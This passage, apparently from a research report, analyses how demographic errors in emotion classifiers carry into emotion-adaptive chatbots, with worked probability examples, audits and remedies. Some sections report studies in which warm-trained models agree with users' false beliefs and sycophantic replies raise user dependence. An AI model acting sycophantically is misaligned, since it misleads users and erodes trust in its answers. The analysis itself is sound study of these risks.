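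*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) therefore cautions against treating unequal false positive rates as proof of bad software, since these rates usually differ when base rates do. The rate can also fall without improvement for users. If the bank added 950 easy calm turns to group B's test and the software labeled them all correctly, the false positive rate would halve to 7.5%, but group B would still get the same 142.5 needless apologies.

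### What the audits supply

To replace the invented numbers, a developer would most need each group's false positive rate. Rhue's comparison of basketball players doesn't provide it, because one group's average anger score can be twice another's whether or not their labels differ. If 100 faces each score 1 out of 100 for anger, raising every score to 2 doubles the average without changing any labels. Raising one face's score to 100 and leaving the others at 1 nearly doubles the average and changes one label.

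Khan and Stinson come closer, although they tested research classifiers. Their results imply that a negative label was correct about 44% of the time for White people and 16% for Black people (its positive predictive value). The equation then gives a false positive rate about four times as high for Black people if both groups showed negative expressions equally often and the classifiers recognised those expressions equally well in each group, but neither condition is known to hold.

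For age, the false-alarm rate comes almost directly from Wang's test of research classifiers. One classifier labelled 63% of older adults' neutral faces sad or angry. It labelled 90.5% of young adults' neutral faces correctly, so it can have called at most 9.5% of them sad or angry. Over 950 calm turns per group, those rates would produce about 600 false alarms for older users and at most about 90 for young ones, a much larger gap than in the invented example. However, Wang's test used posed photographs. Kim and colleagues tested commercial products by age, but their accuracy figures don't give the share of calm older faces that the software labelled angry.

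The figures available by group for FaceReader are true positive rates. In the Taiwanese photographs used in *The cross-race effect in automatic facial expression recognition violates measurement invariance*, FaceReader recognised 19 of 22 angry younger faces but only 3 of 12 angry older ones. At these rates, if 50 of each group's 1,000 turns were angry, it would miss about 7 from younger users and 37 or 38 from older ones. Here the gap does depend on how much harm a miss causes, but twelve faces are too few for a reliable estimate.

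Other evidence suggests that FaceReader makes many mistakes on neutral faces. *FaceReaderi tapsus emotsioonide aratundmisel* (Holzmann, 2026) tested it on 108 volunteers who expressed or concealed emotions on request. FaceReader recognised neutral expressions at most 59% of the time, far below the near-perfect results of other commercial products on posed photographs. Its false positive rate for "angry" could still be low, since a neutral face can also be mislabelled as other emotions. The paper does not break the result down by race or age.

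The true state in the formula should be the emotion the user felt, which none of these audits measured. A developer would have to ask users how they felt, and also find out how often each group is frustrated and how much a wrong reply harms its members. The audits don't measure that harm, and without knowing it, a developer can't tell from even a precise false positive rate whether the adaptation leaves a group better off.

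## What enlarges or reduces the inherited error

In the single-turn calculation, every wrong "frustrated" label produced one needless apology, so the gap between groups was the same for replies as for labels. In a real chatbot, the gap in wrongly changed replies can be larger, in percentage points, than the gap in wrong labels. This can happen when the chatbot adds up evidence over many video frames or learns from users' reactions. The gap in replies can also be smaller, for example when the chatbot gives more weight to a user's calm words than to a cross-looking face.

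### Adding up evidence from many frames

Suppose a chatbot uses a filter to keep a running estimate of whether the user is frustrated. The filter assumes that the classifier outputs "angry" in 60% of frames from frustrated users and 10% of frames from calm ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) By Bayes' rule, an "angry" frame multiplies the odds of frustration by 0.6 / 0.1, or 6. Any other frame multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44.

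Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. An "angry" frame adds 1.79 to the log odds, and any other frame subtracts 0.81. If the classifier outputs "angry" in a share $q$ of a calm user's frames, the average change per frame is

$$\Delta(q) = q\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1} + (1-q)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9} \approx 2.60\,q - 0.81$$

The classifier misreads calm users in group A in 10% of frames, the value of $q$ that the filter assumes, so each frame subtracts 0.55 on average from the log odds of frustration. It misreads calm users in group B in 40% of frames, so each frame adds 0.23 on average. If the filter starts from a 5% probability of frustration, the log odds start at −2.94. After 20 frames at these average rates, they reach 1.66 for group B, a probability of about 84%. For group A, the probability falls to about one in a million.

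The average change is zero when $q$ is 0.81 / 2.60, or about 31%. When $q$ is lower, more video of a calm user moves the filter's estimate toward calm, and when $q$ is higher, it moves the estimate toward frustrated.

Individual users will have more or fewer frames labelled "angry" than the average. The filter puts the probability of frustration above 50% if at least 8 of 20 frames are labelled "angry", or at least 33 of 100. The table shows how many calm users would reach that threshold.

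| Calm frames labelled "angry" | Judged frustrated after 20 frames | Judged frustrated after 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | almost none |
| 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 58% | 94% |

Groups A and B differ by 30 percentage points in their labels, but by 58 points in the filter's judgements after 20 frames and by 94 after 100. If the classifier misread group B in only 25% of frames, the filter would instead shrink a 15-point gap to 10 points after 20 frames and 4 after 100. An audit of single frames would find a gap in both cases, but couldn't show whether the filter would widen or narrow it.

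The tipping point applies to each person's error rate, not to the group's average. As in the ten-turn example, the average can be only 15% even if the classifier misreads a tenth of the group's members 60% of the time. That average is well below the tipping point, but the filter would soon estimate a probability close to 100% that those members were frustrated.

The calculation assumes that the user stays calm throughout and that errors in different frames are independent. Real frames resemble one another, so their errors tend to repeat. If every frame repeated the first one's label, 20 frames would contain no more information than one, but the filter would still count them as 20 separate pieces of evidence. It would then misjudge 10% of group A and 40% of group B, and the gap would be 30 points again. Real video lies somewhere between these cases, so 58 points is closer to a worst case than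 to a forecast.

A filter that allows for changes of mood, as Aura's controller does, gradually gives old evidence less weight. Suppose its model has 1% of calm users becoming frustrated and 19% of frustrated users calming down between frames. If every frame supplied group B's average evidence, the estimated probability of frustration would level off at about 26% instead of passing 84%. But two mistaken "angry" labels in a row would still raise it from 5% to 60%. If errors were independent between frames, both frames in a given pair would be labelled "angry" for 16% of calm users in group B and 1% in group A, so a fourfold difference in labels would become a sixteenfold one.

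Requiring more certainty before the chatbot changes its reply helps mainly in short conversations. If the threshold were 90% instead of 50%, the first filter would misclassify 40% of calm users in group B after 20 frames, down from 58%. After 100 frames, it would still misclassify about 91%. A cooldown, which makes the chatbot wait before it switches styles again, limits how often it switches but can prolong a wrongly chosen style.

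The filter goes wrong because it applies one group's error rate to another, not because it accumulates evidence. If it had used the correct 40% error rate for calm users in group B, the same 20 frames would have lowered the probability of frustration from 5% to about 1%.

### When a reply affects the next label

A reply based on a wrong label could also cause the emotion that the label named. Suppose the bank's chatbot apologises to a calm customer before telling her the closing time, and the delay makes her frown. The software then correctly labels her "angry". If one in five needless apologies irritates the user, the false positive rates from the single-turn example, 5% and 15%, mean that the chatbot would irritate users on 1% of group A's calm turns and 3% of group B's. In the company's records, the software would appear to have detected these users' anger early, making it look more accurate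 for group B than it was.

This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, showed people erroneous algorithmic scores of themselves and found that their behaviour shifted towards the scores. A chatbot that remarks on a user's frustration similarly discloses its assessment. The finding applies less well to a chatbot that changes its style without comment, because the user isn't told the assessment. Such a chatbot could still irritate people by being unhelpful, as some software engineers have described with ordinary chatbots.

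A chatbot that remembers its users could carry an error from one conversation to the next. For example, if it stored the note "often frustrated", it might start the next conversation with a 30% probability that the user is frustrated, instead of 5%. A single frame labeled "angry" would then raise that probability to 72%, compared with 24% for a user without the note. This design is hypothetical, and the calculation doesn't show that any company's chatbot works this way.

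Training on users' reactions could either correct the error or entrench it. If calm users rate needless apologies poorly, training will discourage them. But people may like being soothed even when the chatbot has misjudged them, and training would then reinforce the error. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment in which sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree too readily, increased users' trust in a chatbot, their preference for it and their dependence on it. A needless apology is not flattery, so the experiment supports this second possibility only by analogy.

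Even honest ratings may not protect a small group. In the single-turn example, when a miss was twice as bad as a needless apology, adaptation helped group A and harmed group B. If nine in ten users belonged to group A, users would be better off on average, and training on average ratings would reward adaptation.

### People who see the labels

Some emotion labels reach people as well as chatbots. A bank employee who takes over a conversation might see that the software labelled the customer "angry", and a company might pay people to check labels before it trains its next classifier. Experiments provide direct evidence that biased labels change human judgement in such cases.

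Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

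The researchers then had new participants judge sets of faces, see the network's answer and decide whether to change their own. On average, these participants called 50% of the sets "more sad" before they had seen any of the network's answers, 56% during the interaction and 61% in the last block of trials. The last two figures count only first answers, which participants gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and weren't just copying its answers.

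People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. They changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the network's answers. The network was more biased than the human partners, and participants also gave more weight to answers they believed came from AI. When the researchers presented the network as a person, only 55% of answers in the last block were "more sad".

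The first half of the experiment also helps explain how a classifier can exaggerate its raters' bias. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on accurate labels with a 3-point tilt towards "more sad", its answers had the same tilt. When they trained it on random labels with that tilt, it classified every set as "more sad". Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the best strategy is to always give the more common answer.

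Resting faces, on which raters often disagree, could produce a milder version of this. In an extreme case, raters might call 47% of group A's resting faces angry and 53% of group B's, with the labels random within each group. A network that could tell the groups apart would then minimise its errors by calling all of group A neutral and all of group B angry. The 6-point gap in the raters' labels would become a 100-point gap in the network's output. Real labels are less random than this, so real networks should widen the gap much less.

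The experiment did not compare demographic groups, and the faces were computer blends of sad and happy expressions. It shows that people can adopt a classifier's general bias, but not that they adopt a bias against one group. Rhue (2019) offers some evidence on that point in *Beauty is in the AI of the Beholder*, a study in which people rated photographs of 26 Miss America contestants. Face++'s beauty scores varied with skin tone, and participants' own beauty ratings showed this bias only if they had seen those scores. Their age estimates did not become biased in this way, perhaps because age has a right answer and beauty doesn't. Judging emotion in an ambiguous face is probably more like judging beauty than judging age.

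In Rhue's 2024 study, people labelled the emotions in faces with the help of scores from three commercial products. They still relied on the scores when they had information about how unfair the products were, although the scores influenced them less when the emotion was easy to recognise. The fairness information did not lead them to discount the scores selectively, which would be necessary to cancel out the disparities, and there was some evidence that it made their labels less consistent with the expressions. A company therefore can't assume that an on-screen warning will make its employees correct the software's errors.

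A label may also affect how an employee interprets everything else the customer does. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022) skewed the emotion scores that viewers saw beside a video of a person. The viewers in their first experiment were 44 Japanese students. Negative scores made viewers see the person's emotions, words and actions more negatively, and positive scores had the opposite effect. An employee who sees "angry" beside a calm customer's name might hear a plain question as a complaint.

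An accurate system has the opposite effect. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm improved their own later estimates, while working with a biased one skewed them. The two effects were equally strong, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. People who have absorbed a classifier's bias may therefore not realize it.

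### Warmer replies with more mistakes

A wrong label can also do more damage if the soothing style makes the chatbot's answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while trying to keep their content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

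| Question put to the model | Extra errors by the warm version |
|---|---|
| no personal remark or opinion added | 7.4 points |
| user expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| user states a false belief | 11 points |
| user states a false belief and expresses an emotion | 12.1 points |

For example, a user might say that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. A warm model was more likely than its original version to sympathise and agree. Expressions of anger or happiness did not significantly change the gap between the two, so a false "sad" label may be riskier in this respect than a false "angry" one.

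Training models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it, so the drop probably comes from the warmth rather than from retraining itself. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

An emotion-adaptive chatbot is more likely to get its warmth from an instruction in its prompt than from retraining. An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested such instructions on two models. They reduced accuracy less than retraining did, and less consistently, but errors still rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when users stated false beliefs.

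Suppose a chatbot becomes warm only when the software labels a user sad, and the warm style adds 7.4 errors per 100 answers. If the software mislabels 5% of calm turns in group A and 15% in group B, it causes about 4 extra wrong answers per 1,000 calm turns for group A and 11 for group B. These wrong answers are far rarer than the misplaced warm replies, but a wrong answer about a medicine can do much more harm than an unwanted apology. Older users might be especially at risk, since some research classifiers often labelled older people's neutral faces sad.

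The larger figure of 11.9 points may not apply to misread faces, because users in the experiment expressed sadness in words, which a calm user who merely looks sad would not do. A developer could add "the user looks sad" to the prompt, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether a model treats such a note like the user's own words. All five models tested are also well behind current ones.

### Whether models trust the words or the face

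A chatbot that gives more weight to the user's words than to their face will inherit less of the demographic and cultural error in facial expression recognition. Tests of multimodal models suggest that many do rely more on words or voice, though for reasons that developers could easily change.

The benchmark *EmoMM* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 clips in Chinese and English, with separate emotion labels for the words, the voice and the video. The researchers measured how much each source contributed to the models' accuracy, averaged over every combination of sources. Video's share of the total contribution fell from 33.3% when all three sources agreed to 20.8% when at least one conflicted with the clip's overall emotion. The models followed a correct source most readily when it was the words, then the voice, then the video.

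Han, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning*, found a similar neglect of the face, but in favour of the voice. They assembled 1,500 clips from films and television. In 500, only the video matched the true emotion, and in another 500, only the audio did. Emotion-LLaMA, a research model, scored 12% lower on the clips where only the video matched than on those where only the audio did.

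Emotion-LLaMA favors voice over face partly because of how it receives its input. It represents a clip's video with 256 tokens (the units of input it processes) and its audio with one. Its attention is spread thinly over the video, much of which shows nothing relevant, and concentrates on the audio. When Han and colleagues trained versions with more copies of the audio token, which added no new information, the preference weakened, and with 256 copies it reversed. A preference for voice over face can therefore depend on a technical detail, and a chatbot's next version might not share it.

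Neither benchmark holds the words fixed while changing the face, which is the more relevant test for the bank customer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) came closer to this test in *When Audio and Video Mislead*. They gave three small multimodal models the transcript of a line of dialogue and up to ten earlier lines, then added either the true audio and video or clips from another conversation. The dialogues came from MELD, which uses the television series *Friends*, and IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations. The table shows how often the models named the right emotion.

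| Model and dialogues | Words only | Words and true video | Words, true audio and video | Video replaced | Audio and video replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MELD | 61.9% | 61.0% | 62.8% | 62.3% | 58.2% |
| Baichuan, MELD | 36.6% | 36.9% | 36.6% | 33.1% | 33.0% |
| MiniCPM, MELD | 43.1% | 41.9% | 44.5% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen, IEMOCAP | 49.8% | 48.2% | 50.4% | 49.7% | 45.4% |
| Baichuan, IEMOCAP | 46.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 47.2% | 43.0% |
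| MiniCPM, IEMOCAP | 45.1% | 46.0% | 47.8% | 47.4% | 46.0% |

Replacing only the video lowered Qwen's and MiniCPM's scores by less than one percentage point, so these models seem to have given the face little weight. It lowered Baichuan's score by 2.0 points on one set of dialogues and 3.5 on the other. When both audio and video were replaced, the models scored lower than they did with words alone in five of the six cases. The words therefore protect against a misleading face to some extent, but less well when the voice is misleading too.

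Adding the true video to the words didn't help much either, raising accuracy in only two of the six cases. For models like these, a camera adds a source of error and little useful information about emotion.

This test probably understates the risk to someone with a stern resting face, which misleads in the same direction every time. The errors from a clip of another conversation vary from line to line, and the clip may sometimes happen to show the right emotion. The replacement audio contained someone else's words, so tone of voice can't account for all the damage it did.

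Results from tests outside emotion recognition are less consistent. *Words or Vision* (2025) found that models tended to follow text over a conflicting image, and that open models did so more than proprietary ones. But in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2025), some models favoured the image and others the caption when the two conflicted, such as when a picture of a dog was captioned as a cat. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (Jing and Laban, 2026) cites experiments in which models mostly followed a speaker's words over the voice, even when instructed to trust the voice. In its own tests, models made more mistakes when voice and words disagreed, so a model may not consistently follow either.

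Many researchers regard models' neglect of the face as a fault and are trying to correct it. Sun and colleagues' correction raised accuracy on conflicting clips by 5.16%. The dataset *E-THER* (2025) marks moments in therapy conversations when people's expressions don't match their words, so that models can learn to respond to the mismatch. Giving faces more weight would help a client who says "I'm fine" while close to tears, but it would harm the bank customer, whose words are accurate and whose face is misleading.

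*Empathic Prompting* (2025) uses a compromise. Its chatbot receives FaceReader's scores along with the user's text, but is instructed to respond to the text first and use the scores to adjust its tone. If the two conflict, it is instructed to mention this gently and ask about it. The resting face described earlier, with a FaceReader valence of −0.3, falls outside the prompt's neutral range of −0.2 to +0.2 but far short of the −0.6 at which the chatbot becomes calm and reassuring.

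Asking users how they feel lets them correct a mistake. But the chatbot would ask most often when the software misreads faces, so demographic groups that are misread more often would also be questioned about their mood more often. None of the studies mentioned so far measured a face-adaptive chatbot's replies by demographic group, so it is unknown how large this difference is or how much the chatbot amplifies the software's error, if at all.

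A model could also give less weight to a face that shows little expression. *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition* (2025) tried this by including the strength of the expression in a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, which also received the context. The correlation between the model's valence estimates and the reference values rose from 0.58 to 0.68. This should help people whose faces are at rest, if the software measures their expressions correctly. If it mistakes wrinkles for a strong frown, the model will give the misread face more weight instead of less.

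Words also lose their protective effect if the chatbot counts them once per message and the face once per frame. Suppose the customer's calm wording is five times as likely from a calm user as from a frustrated one. That wording nearly cancels a single "angry" frame in the filter example, leaving the probability of frustration at about 6%. After 20 frames at group B's average rate, the same wording would reduce the probability only from 84% to about 51%.

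### When the words are misread too

Software can misread words as well as faces. In the user study *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), language models often mistook the emotion in a story for the speaker's present mood. People who used words such as "scared" about a past event could get a negative label even if they ended the conversation at ease. Users' words still revealed more about their feelings than their faces did, since many people kept a blank expression.

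Errors in reading emotion from words can also differ by group. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared emotion labels for tweets that had many or few features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. People labelled 875 tweets from the Los Angeles area. For tweets with many of these features, the reference labels came only from African American annotators who speak the dialect.

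SpanEmo, a widely used text classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 25% on the tweets with few dialect features and 60% on those with many. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but its rate was 2.8 times as high on the tweets with many dialect features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many. Latimer, a model trained further on more diverse texts to make it fairer, still had a false positive rate for anger 2.6 times as high on those tweets as on the ones with few dialect features.

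Swearing may explain part of this. Labels from the models and from annotators who don't speak the dialect depended more on its profane expressions than labels from annotators who do. The software could therefore label a friendly joke as angry because it contains a swear word. People probably swear less when they ask a bank about its opening hours, so the gap may be smaller in a customer-service chatbot.

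The exact rates are also uncertain. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, one or two people labelled each dialect tweet, and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014. The researchers also used a low threshold for SpanEmo, counting an emotion as present if its score reached 0.05, which probably inflated its false positive rates for both sets of tweets. But the four best-performing models all had at least twice the false positive rate for anger on the dialect tweets as on the other set, so the direction of the gap is much better established than its size.

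Checking the face against the words could reduce mistakes for both groups but increase the ratio between their error rates. Suppose the chatbot apologises only if both the face and the words look angry. The face classifier wrongly flags 5% of calm turns in group A and 15% in group B, and the text classifier wrongly flags 25% and 60%, as SpanEmo did with the two sets of tweets. If the errors are independent, the chatbot apologises needlessly on 1.25% of group A's calm turns and 9% of group B's. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 8, but group B's rate rises from three times group A's to about seven times.

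A language model may also interpret the same words differently when it has information about the person. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 405B name the emotion in written scenarios while playing people of different backgrounds. It was less accurate as a woman than as a man, as a Black person than as a White person, and as someone with a low income than as someone with a high income. As a physically disabled person, it misclassified 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration". The test measured how the model predicts such people would respond to a scenario, not how it interprets a disabled user's own message. But the result is a reason to check whether a chatbot with a user's disability stored in its memory is more likely to treat that user as frustrated.

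## Remedies, company decisions and law

A company can make its chatbot's replies more equal by improving the emotion labels or by limiting what the chatbot does with them. Nearly all the evidence on improving labels comes from research classifiers, so a vendor would have to test the same changes on its own product.

### Changing the classifier

Of the remedies, better training data has the strongest evidence. Wang removed most of an age gap by retraining one step of a network on a mix of ages, and Chen and Joo removed nearly all of a gap between men and women by relabelling pictures. New pictures help when the software was trained on too few faces like the user's. If raters have judged a group's faces too harshly, more pictures with the same kind of labels would repeat the bias, so the developer has to correct the labels instead. Adding pictures and correcting labels both cost money, and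 suitable pictures of some groups are hard to find.

Developers often balance the emotions in the training data too, so that the network doesn't neglect the rarer ones. This can cause false alarms in a chatbot. A classifier trained on equal numbers of neutral, angry and happy faces produces scores suited to a population in which a third of people are angry. The developer can correct for this by adjusting each score $p_i$:

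$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\,u_i/t_i}{\sum_j p_j\,u_j/t_j}$$

Here $u_i$ is how common emotion $i$ is among the chatbot's users, and $t_i$ is how common it was in training. The bank customer's heavy brow skewed her scores to 0.45 for neutral, 0.49 for angry and 0.06 for happy. If 90% of the bank's customers are neutral, 5% angry and 5% happy, her corrected scores for neutral and angry are about 0.94 and 0.06, and the system correctly labels her neutral.

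The correction doesn't require the bank to know her race or age. But the software now labels a face "angry" only if the original score for "angry" is more than 18 times the score for "neutral", so it will miss many angry customers. It will still mislabel any resting face that the classifier scores as almost certainly angry.

A developer can also treat groups differently on purpose. Noldus does this with its East Asian face model, which did little better than the general model in the company's own test. A simpler method is to require a higher score before the software labels someone from a group it tends to misread as "frustrated". In the single-turn example, the software wrongly labelled 5% of group A's calm turns and 15% of group B's, and recognised 70% of frustrated turns in both groups. If the scores for calm and frustrated turns follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold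 until group B's false positive rate falls to 5% would reduce the share of its frustrated turns that the software recognises from 70% to about 47%.

| Threshold | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Missed frustration, A | Missed frustration, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 47.5 | 142.5 | 15 | 15 |
| higher for B only | 47.5 | 47.5 | 15 | 27 |
| higher for everyone | 11.5 | 47.5 | 27 | 27 |

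(The figures are per 1,000 turns in each group.)

Raising the threshold for group B alone equalises the false alarms, but the software then misses nearly twice as much of that group's frustration. Raising it for everyone cuts the gap in false alarms from 95 to 36, and the developer doesn't need to know which group each user belongs to. Both groups are better off with the higher common threshold than with the original one if a miss is twice as bad as a needless apology, but if it is five times as bad, group B still gains and group A loses.

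Any group-specific correction requires the chatbot to ask users for their race or age, or to guess it from their faces. Users may refuse to answer, and people of mixed ancestry may not fit any of the available models. Guessing adds a second classifier, whose mistakes give some users the wrong correction.

Calibrating the software to each person's neutral face avoids this problem. If the bank customer's resting face scores 0.3 for "angry", the software can subtract 0.3 and respond only to increases, which corrects errors that would otherwise recur on every turn. But calibration needs some frames in which the customer is calm, so it can fail for someone who is already annoyed when the chat opens. The study of tennis players supports calibration in general, but none of the audits described so far measured a group gap with and without it.

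Software can also return no label when its confidence is low. Microsoft's classifier mostly did this on dark photographs, where it made far fewer errors than Amazon's. Withholding labels helps only if the classifier's confidence is usually low when it is wrong. If it gives an older person's resting face a score of 95% for "sad", that label will pass any reasonable threshold. If one group's faces score below the threshold more often, its members get less of any benefit from the adaptation.

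### A classifier that passed its makers' own certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald improved a research classifier until it passed part of a structured assessment. The classifier came from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads the viewer's face and the film changes its story in response. For the assessment, they used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that covers fairness, reliability, transparency, autonomy and control, safety and security, and data protection, but they assessed only the first two.

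Their reconstruction of the original classifier classified faces as showing anger, fear, calm or surprise with 53.88% accuracy. Its training data had no demographic information, so nobody could have checked it for gaps between demographic groups. The researchers built a larger network, added pictures, simulated poor lighting and head coverings, and used the FairFace software to label faces by race, sex and age. Accuracy rose to 68.19%.

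| Group | Accuracy of the improved classifier |
|---|---|
| Caucasian | nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| female | 69.78% |
| male | 66.22% |
| under 70 | over 68% in each age group |
| 70 or over | 45.61% |

The largest gap by race was 7.85 percentage points, or about a quarter more errors on African-American faces than on Caucasian ones. Autischer and colleagues call this acceptable but don't say how large a gap would be unacceptable. The classifier met their minimum accuracy of 60% overall but fell more than 14 points short for people aged 70 or over. They did not fix this because they couldn't find more pictures of people that old, and because older people are not the installation's main audience. They add that other uses would require a solution before certification, so a bank with many retired customers, for example, could not rely on this pass.

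The race figures may also understate the gap, because any people FairFace assigned to the wrong group would have moved the groups' results closer together. Accuracy across four emotions doesn't measure how often the classifier calls a calm face angry, which a chatbot developer needs to know. The researchers halved the number of calm pictures in the training data to balance the emotions, so false alarms could be a problem among users who are mostly calm.

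The reliability result has a similar weakness. The original classifier's average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it split its scores equally among the four emotions. The researchers also measured how evenly it spread its scores, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The original classifier's entropy was 1.38, close to the maximum for four emotions ($\ln 4$, or about 1.39), so it gave all four nearly equal probability. The improved classifier had an entropy of 0.53 and an average confidence of 78.7%, which Autischer and colleagues count as better reliability. But it was right only about 68% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 10 percentage points. A chatbot that used its scores without correction would rely on them too much. The study doesn't report confidence by group, so the overconfidence could be worse for older people.

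The exercise uncovered faults that were not visible in the original accuracy figures, and it led to a better classifier. It did not show that the classifier complies with EU law, because the researchers assessed their own work and left out four of the six areas. The Fraunhofer catalogue is also not one of the official standards that give a company a legal presumption of compliance, which were still unfinished when the researchers wrote.

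### Changing what the chatbot does with a label

A chatbot developer who buys labels from a vendor usually can't retrain the classifier but can change the response policy. One option is to replace the label "frustrated" with the probability $P$ that the user really is frustrated. If a miss is $m$ times as bad as a needless apology, the chatbot should soothe the user only when

$$P > \frac{1}{1+m}$$

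For $m = 2$, soothing is worthwhile only if the probability that a "frustrated" label is right exceeds one third. In the single-turn example, that probability is 42% for group A and 20% for group B. A chatbot that used each group's own probability would soothe users in group A when they were labeled frustrated and ignore the label for users in group B. Group B's loss would fall from 172.5 to 100 units.

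More often, the developer knows only the average for all users. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 27%, and the chatbot would soothe nobody. If nine in ten users belong to group A, the average is 38%, and the chatbot would soothe everyone with the label, including the members of group B whom soothing harms. Reporting uncertainty therefore protects a small group only if someone has measured the error rate for that group.

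Letting the emotion label trigger only minor changes limits the damage from each mistake, though it doesn't make the label more accurate. In the earlier example, group B's extra false alarms wasted minutes if each added an apology, but hours if each triggered a transfer to staff. A cautious policy might let the label soften the tone or add a button for a simpler explanation, but never remove information or transfer the user. This also reduces the benefits, because a customer who badly needs a person would have to ask for one. The case for this remedy rests mostly on arithmetic, since nobody appears to have tested its effects by group.

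The chatbot could also ask before it adapts, for example whether the user wants a shorter answer. If it asked whenever the software output "frustrated", it would interrupt group A on about 83 of every 1,000 turns and group B on about 178. Asking everyone at the same point, such as after the first answer, would remove that difference but interrupt more people overall.

If users can see the label, they can correct it or switch the adaptation off. This would help most with recurring errors. In the ten-turn example, some members of group B got six needless apologies each. If the first correction held for the rest of the conversation, they would get only one. But users have to know that something is wrong, and no participant in the Aura study reported noticing a change mid-response. A line on the screen such as "you look frustrated" would make the error visible, but it might annoy people or, as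 Bauer and Gill's results suggest, shift their behaviour towards the label.

Leaving the camera out removes every error that comes from the face, for every group, without requiring the developer to identify the groups. It also removes any useful information the face would have added. The face seems to add little for the small models that Kim, Kim and colleagues tested, which already had the words, though a stronger model might extract more from it. Errors in reading the words, such as the false "angry" labels for tweets in African American Vernacular English, would remain.

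### A test with the same words and different faces

To find out whether a chatbot treats groups unequally, a tester could keep the words the same and change only the face. The tester would film people from each group, unposed, as they read a bank's web page, and then ask them how they felt. For each person who reported feeling calm, a program would play the recording to the chatbot as camera input while sending the same questions about opening hours, fees and lost cards. It would also send the questions with no camera input. Because a language model's replies vary by chance, the tester would have to repeat the no-camera version many times to measure how much they normally vary.

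The number of people matters more than the number of questions, since the software may misread the same face every time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

people in each group. For rates of 5% and 15%, that is about 137. Detecting a smaller gap would take many more. By comparison, FACES has only 57 older people, and one of the skin-tone comparisons in *TrustSkin* relied on 52 images of dark skin.

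Raters who can't see the faces would then check each reply for needless apologies, missing information and wrong answers. Suppose 2% of the no-camera replies contain a needless apology, compared with 6% for group A's faces and 14% for group B's. The camera then adds 4 percentage points for group A and 12 for group B, a gap of 8 points. If the software mislabelled 5% of group A's faces and 15% of group B's, the chatbot passed on most of the 10-point gap in error rates.

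The tester could play the recordings again with every label forced to "neutral". If the gap in replies disappears, the labels caused it. This step isn't possible with a multimodal model that produces no separate label, but the no-camera comparison still works. The tester should also run ten-turn conversations, because a filter may widen a gap that is small on a single turn. The test should include people who said they were frustrated, so that it counts misses as well as false alarms.

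Publishing test results could be a remedy. *Whose Risks Count?* cites a case in which companies reduced demographic gaps in their AI systems after an outside audit exposed them. MorphCast's terms would prevent a customer from publishing such results without the company's consent, so a bank that wants to publish them should settle permission before it signs.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the vendors that stayed

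In June 2022, after a two-year review, Microsoft released a "Responsible A.I. Standard". Fortune (2022) reported that the company would retire software that infers emotional states and attributes such as gender and age. New customers lost access that week, according to Popular Science's *Why Microsoft is rolling back its AI-powered facial analysis tech*, and existing customers were to lose it later.

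Microsoft's reasons went beyond accuracy. Engadget's *Microsoft will phase out facial recognition AI that could detect emotions* lists concerns about privacy and discrimination, and the lack of both an agreed definition of emotions and a general link between expressions and emotions. Better training data might have reduced a gap between groups, but it could not have created such a link. The lack of a link is consistent with Durán and Fernández-Dols's finding that people usually don't make the expected face when they feel an emotion.

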